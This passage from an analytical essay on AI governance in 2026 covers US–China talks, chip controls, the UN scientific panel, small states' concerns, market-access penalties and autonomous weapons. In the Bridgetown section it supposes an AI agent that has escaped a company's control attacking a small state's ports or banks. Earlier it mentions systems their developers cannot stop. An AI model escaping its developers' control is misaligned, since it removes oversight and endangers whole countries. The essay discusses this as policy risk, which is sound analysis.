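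His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made the same objection to the Security Council in September. Kratsios had said much the same there a year earlier, when he also dismissed talk of "so-called existential risk" as an obstacle to progress. Someone who holds that view sees no common purpose to enforce, and so has no reason to ask who should enforce it.

Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the administration also planned to press the G20, a group of large economies, not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. The United States is due to host the G20's leaders in Miami in mid-December. Patrick (2026) describes in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* an American effort to pare down the agenda, with a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi as the main attraction. As of 21 November, officials expected that meeting to deal with tariffs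 and the trade truce, which runs until 10 January.

There are substantive arguments for the American position. Rules written early may fit the technology badly, and a large bureaucracy is slow to correct them. Every government has a vote in the General Assembly, including those that want AI mainly to watch their own citizens. After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models already in use in cyberattacks.

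On that last argument, the American lead is a safety measure, so anything that narrows it, including a freeze, is a danger. This is somewhat persuasive for criminals and hackers, because a defender with better models can find weaknesses first. It is much weaker for loss of control, because a system that its own developers cannot stop is no safer if it was built in the United States. China is also unlikely to accept a safety rule that requires it to stay behind the United States.

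### China's case for the United Nations

Guo said in September that China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in building "a fairer and more equitable global AI governance system". On this view, the rules should come from a body in which every state is represented, and poorer countries should have access to the technology as well as protection from it. China had some success with this idea in 2024, when the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. The United States supported that resolution, and China supported an American one on safe AI the same year.

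China has also built support outside the UN. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese companies also publish strong models that anyone can download, which may be more useful than a seat on a committee to a government without data centres.

The case for giving the UN a central role is fair but incomplete. Most people live in countries that have no part in talks between Washington and Beijing, and American export controls do deny some of those countries the best chips. But a central UN role also suits China, because it would constrain China very little. General Assembly resolutions do not bind anyone, China can veto binding ones in the Security Council, and many developing countries vote with it.

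Xi has asked for cooperation on safety without accepting a slower pace. According to People's Daily's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), he told Trump in September that the two countries had even more reason to cooperate on AI than to compete, and urged them to draw on each other's strengths. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators read American interest in the talks as a sign that Washington feared it was losing the race. A government that thinks its rival wants a pause because the rival is losing will not want to grant one, and if that government is actually behind, a pause would keep it behind. China gives a similar reason for staying out of nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, which Trump asked it to join at the September summit.

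Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, set out the principles behind this position after the Washington summit. *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a paid supplement from Chinese state media in the Los Angeles Times, gives his definitions. Respect means accepting each other's sovereignty and choice of social system. Fairness rules out seeking a one-sided absolute advantage. Reciprocity means that neither state stands above the other. Vattel and Oppenheim would have agreed with nearly all of this. These principles allow a channel, talks and even mutual inspections, but they rule out a body that could find China guilty, because it would stand above China.

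### Chip controls in the week of the summit

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the new limits also cover data centres outside China where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The best chip Chinese buyers can get with a licence is still Nvidia's H200, which is in the company's second tier. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

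China has powerful leverage because it produces most of the world's gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. Its suspension of a ban on selling them to the United States was due to expire later in November. Each government can therefore hurt the other's industry, and neither has yet done as much damage as it could. This is a balance of power in Bull's sense, though it rests on control of supplies rather than on armies.

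The American measure is a kind of enforcement, since it puts a rival at a disadvantage without its consent. But the United States wants to stay ahead and does not claim that China has broken a shared rule. Trump says he would accept a complete end to chip sales, though he told reporters that "China makes chips too" and would make its own if Americans stopped selling.

That drawback also affects safety agreements, because chips are easiest to track while few companies make them. If American controls push China into building a separate industry, as Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times expect, much of the supply will come from factories no outsider has visited. The controls would then have delayed China but made a later limit on both countries harder to verify. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are many years behind. If so, this problem would not arise for some time.

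The United States may not have timed the new limits as a calculated insult. Senior American officials disagree about how many chips to sell, and the limits followed allegations, which China calls a smear, that a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive was a Chinese spy. The chief executive has since resigned. But a government asked to share its methods for testing models will notice when its partner tightens the embargo in the same week. George Chen, a consultant interviewed in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), thought the two governments might start with farm trade, where agreement is easier, and build trust from there.

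### A UN panel and a dialogue

In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in their own names and write a yearly report on what is known about AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss the findings, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses. The obvious model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports gave governments a common set of facts, although governments approve the report summaries line by line.

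In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach and said her country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

Governments cede no authority to the panel, which can only publish and whose members may not recommend particular policies. An American could reply that rules follow reports, roughly as they did with the climate. For a solidarist, this is the best reason to have a panel. Governments that accept the same description of a danger have one fewer thing to disagree about, and Bull's objection to enforcement began from disagreement. But the panel's findings will do little to bring Washington and Beijing together if either rejects the panel itself.

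### Small states and the Bridgetown summit

In November leaders met in Bridgetown, the capital of Barbados. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has proposed an international framework for managing AI risks, and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the argument for small states. She has run a similar campaign before. In 2022 she launched the Bridgetown Initiative, a set of proposals to make international lenders treat countries exposed to climate disasters more generously. Parts of it are now standard practice.

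Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier AI company. A criminal with a capable model could shut down its ports or its few banks, which would do proportionally more damage than the same attack on the United States or China. If the attacker were an AI agent that had escaped a foreign company's control, the government would have no channel to ask what had happened. The channel between Washington and Beijing lowers the risk that the two powers misread each other, but it does not help a third state caught between them.

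Small states also matter to the great powers' own safety, because protection against AI misuse is only as strong as it is in the least protected country. Giving these states money and technical help would therefore benefit the donors too, as it did in the smallpox campaign. Such aid does not require joint enforcement, and it is probably the part of Guterres's agenda with the best chance of success.

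Small states have less to offer in the race to build more capable systems. They can argue that risking everyone's survival requires everyone's consent, and they are right under any theory that counts people as well as governments, but they cannot make those taking the risk listen. At most they can refuse to recognise the United States and China as responsible managers of the problem, and Washington seems able to tolerate that.

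### Market access as a penalty

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, has suggested that countries agree on principles for AI and bar companies that ignore them from selling in their markets.

This would be enforcement without the great powers' consent. The United States or China would veto a Security Council resolution against its own AI companies, and a treaty would bind only the countries that joined. But every state controls its own market. If France, India and Brazil bought only from developers that admit outside auditors, no foreign government could veto that decision. The penalty would fall on companies first and on their governments only indirectly. Nuclear exporters did much the same in the 1970s, though they restricted what they sold rather than what they bought.

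Large markets have changed foreign industries in this way before. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, the United States required tankers that used its ports to have double hulls. Shipowners could hardly give up American trade, and within two years the International Maritime Organization had adopted a similar rule worldwide. But in 2012 the European Union tried to charge foreign airlines for the carbon dioxide from their flights to and from Europe, including the parts outside European airspace. China forbade its airlines to pay and held up orders for European aircraft, and the US Congress passed a law to shield American airlines. The EU suspended the charge for long-haul flights later that year.

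As a rough illustration, suppose a company earns 100 a year, 20 of it from countries that share the principles. If following the principles would cost it 5, it will follow them, because leaving those markets would cost it 20. If they required it to give up a new model worth 30, it would leave, unless those countries accounted for more than 30 of its income. A medium-sized group of countries could therefore enforce modest rules on testing and incident reports. Halting the most capable systems would require a very large group, and even that would not affect a military project that sells nothing.

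A company could also sell a well-tested model in Europe and recklessly train another at home, so the conditions would have to cover its conduct everywhere. That same reach made the airline charge so provocative. Trade law allows some safety restrictions, but the importing countries would have to show that they were not just protecting their own firms. Removing an American model would also hurt the hospitals and banks that depend on it well before it hurt the American company. Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he dislikes.

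Bull's warning about self-appointed police applies to some extent, because different groups of countries could agree on different principles. China might one day require companies to respect its own idea of social stability to enter its market. That would inconvenience companies and perhaps harm free speech, but it would be far less serious than bombing data centres.

### The treaty on autonomous weapons

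Autonomous weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding on each one. Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so any member can block a result. In 2023 Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, but that year the effort suffered a setback. In November he was still arguing that such weapons are politically unacceptable and that states must ban them, according to Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026).

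Most countries support more talks on autonomous weapons, but those with the most important armed forces do not. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted for such talks by 166 to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. A year later the United States also voted against them. Russia and Ukraine are using increasingly autonomous drones against each other, partly because a drone that finds its own target does not need a radio link that the enemy can jam. Governments are therefore being asked to give up a weapon that is becoming more useful, whereas nerve gas was becoming less useful when they gave it up.

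Supporters could leave the Geneva talks and write a treaty among themselves, as others did with landmines in 1997 and cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The bans made the weapons less respectable for a time, but during the war in Ukraine several European countries bordering Russia left the landmine treaty. The promise that Bessent reported from Shenzhen would not replace such a treaty, because his narrower version covers only the decision to begin a major operation, while a ban would cover each attack.

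### Placing the year's agreements and proposals

| Item | Purpose | Does it bind the great powers? | Who enforces it? | Main reason to comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China incident channel | Coexistence | Both, loosely | Nobody | Fear of a misreading |
| Exchange of testing practices | Coexistence, perhaps a little more | Only as far as each chooses | Nobody | Each learns something |
| People in military decisions | Coexistence | Both, if China agrees that it promised this | Each for itself | Accidents would hurt both |
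| American chip controls | Advantage over a rival | China is the main target | The United States | Coercion |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | Common purpose | No | Nobody | Belief, free advice |
| Market access tied to principles | Common purpose | Their companies | Importing states | Calculation |
| Treaty on autonomous weapons | Common purpose | Only if they join | Depends on the text | Belief, calculation |

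Trump's joint guardrails cannot be classified as pluralist or solidarist until someone writes them down. Nothing the United States and China accepted together in 2026 carries a penalty. The two measures that do, chip controls and conditional market access, do not need the target's agreement. The testing exchange comes closest to a common purpose that both accept, and it would come closer if each side promised to act on the results.

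### Does any great power want to manage international society?

The American record on AI fits Buzan's picture of an under-managed world that no great power wants to run. The United States voted against a panel that only writes reports and planned to ask the G20 to build nothing. China fits that picture less well because it founds partnerships, proposes rules and asks for a stronger UN.

Wanting influence over the rules is different from wanting responsibility, though. Bull's great powers had duties as well as rights, and a duty requires giving something up. In the 1960s the two superpowers gave up the option of supplying their allies with nuclear weapons of their own. In 2026 China won friends by offering other countries technology and a voice, but neither it nor the United States gave up any training runs. Both governments speak of responsibility. Bessent spoke of "the responsibilities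 of leadership", and Guo of what two leading AI powers owe to the common welfare, but so far neither government has given up anything to meet these responsibilities.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for the first meeting of all three, and their joint declaration at first looks like evidence against Buzan. La Voce di Venezia's *Trump, Xi e Putin firmano una dichiarazione per ridurre il rischio nucleare* (2026) describes them as assuming the role of guarantors of world peace. According to STL.News' *Trump Reveals China Summit Results and AI Plans* (2026), the declaration has four main commitments: the three support UN reform; they will increase supplies of refined petroleum; they insist on state consent and the legal immunity of officials, and warn the International Criminal Court not to misuse its authority; and they repeat that nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought.

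None of the four points concerns AI. The point about consent and immunity protects the three governments from enforcement by others, and the nuclear one restates a sentence Reagan and Gorbachev agreed on in 1985. KJZZ reports that the meeting led only to further talks on nuclear risks. One of the three guarantors was at war in Ukraine at the time, and another had spent part of the year bombing Iran. They were claiming the rank of great powers more than they were taking on the responsibilities, which is close to what Bull complained of in 1980.

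Buzan's view therefore fits the events of 2026, with a qualification about China's ambitions. But the early stages of the concert he thinks possible might well look like this, with a channel, an exchange of methods and promises that nobody has yet written down. A common definition of a reportable incident would be modest evidence that a concert was forming. A limit that either government kept even though it hurt its own companies would be much stronger evidence, but neither has offered one.
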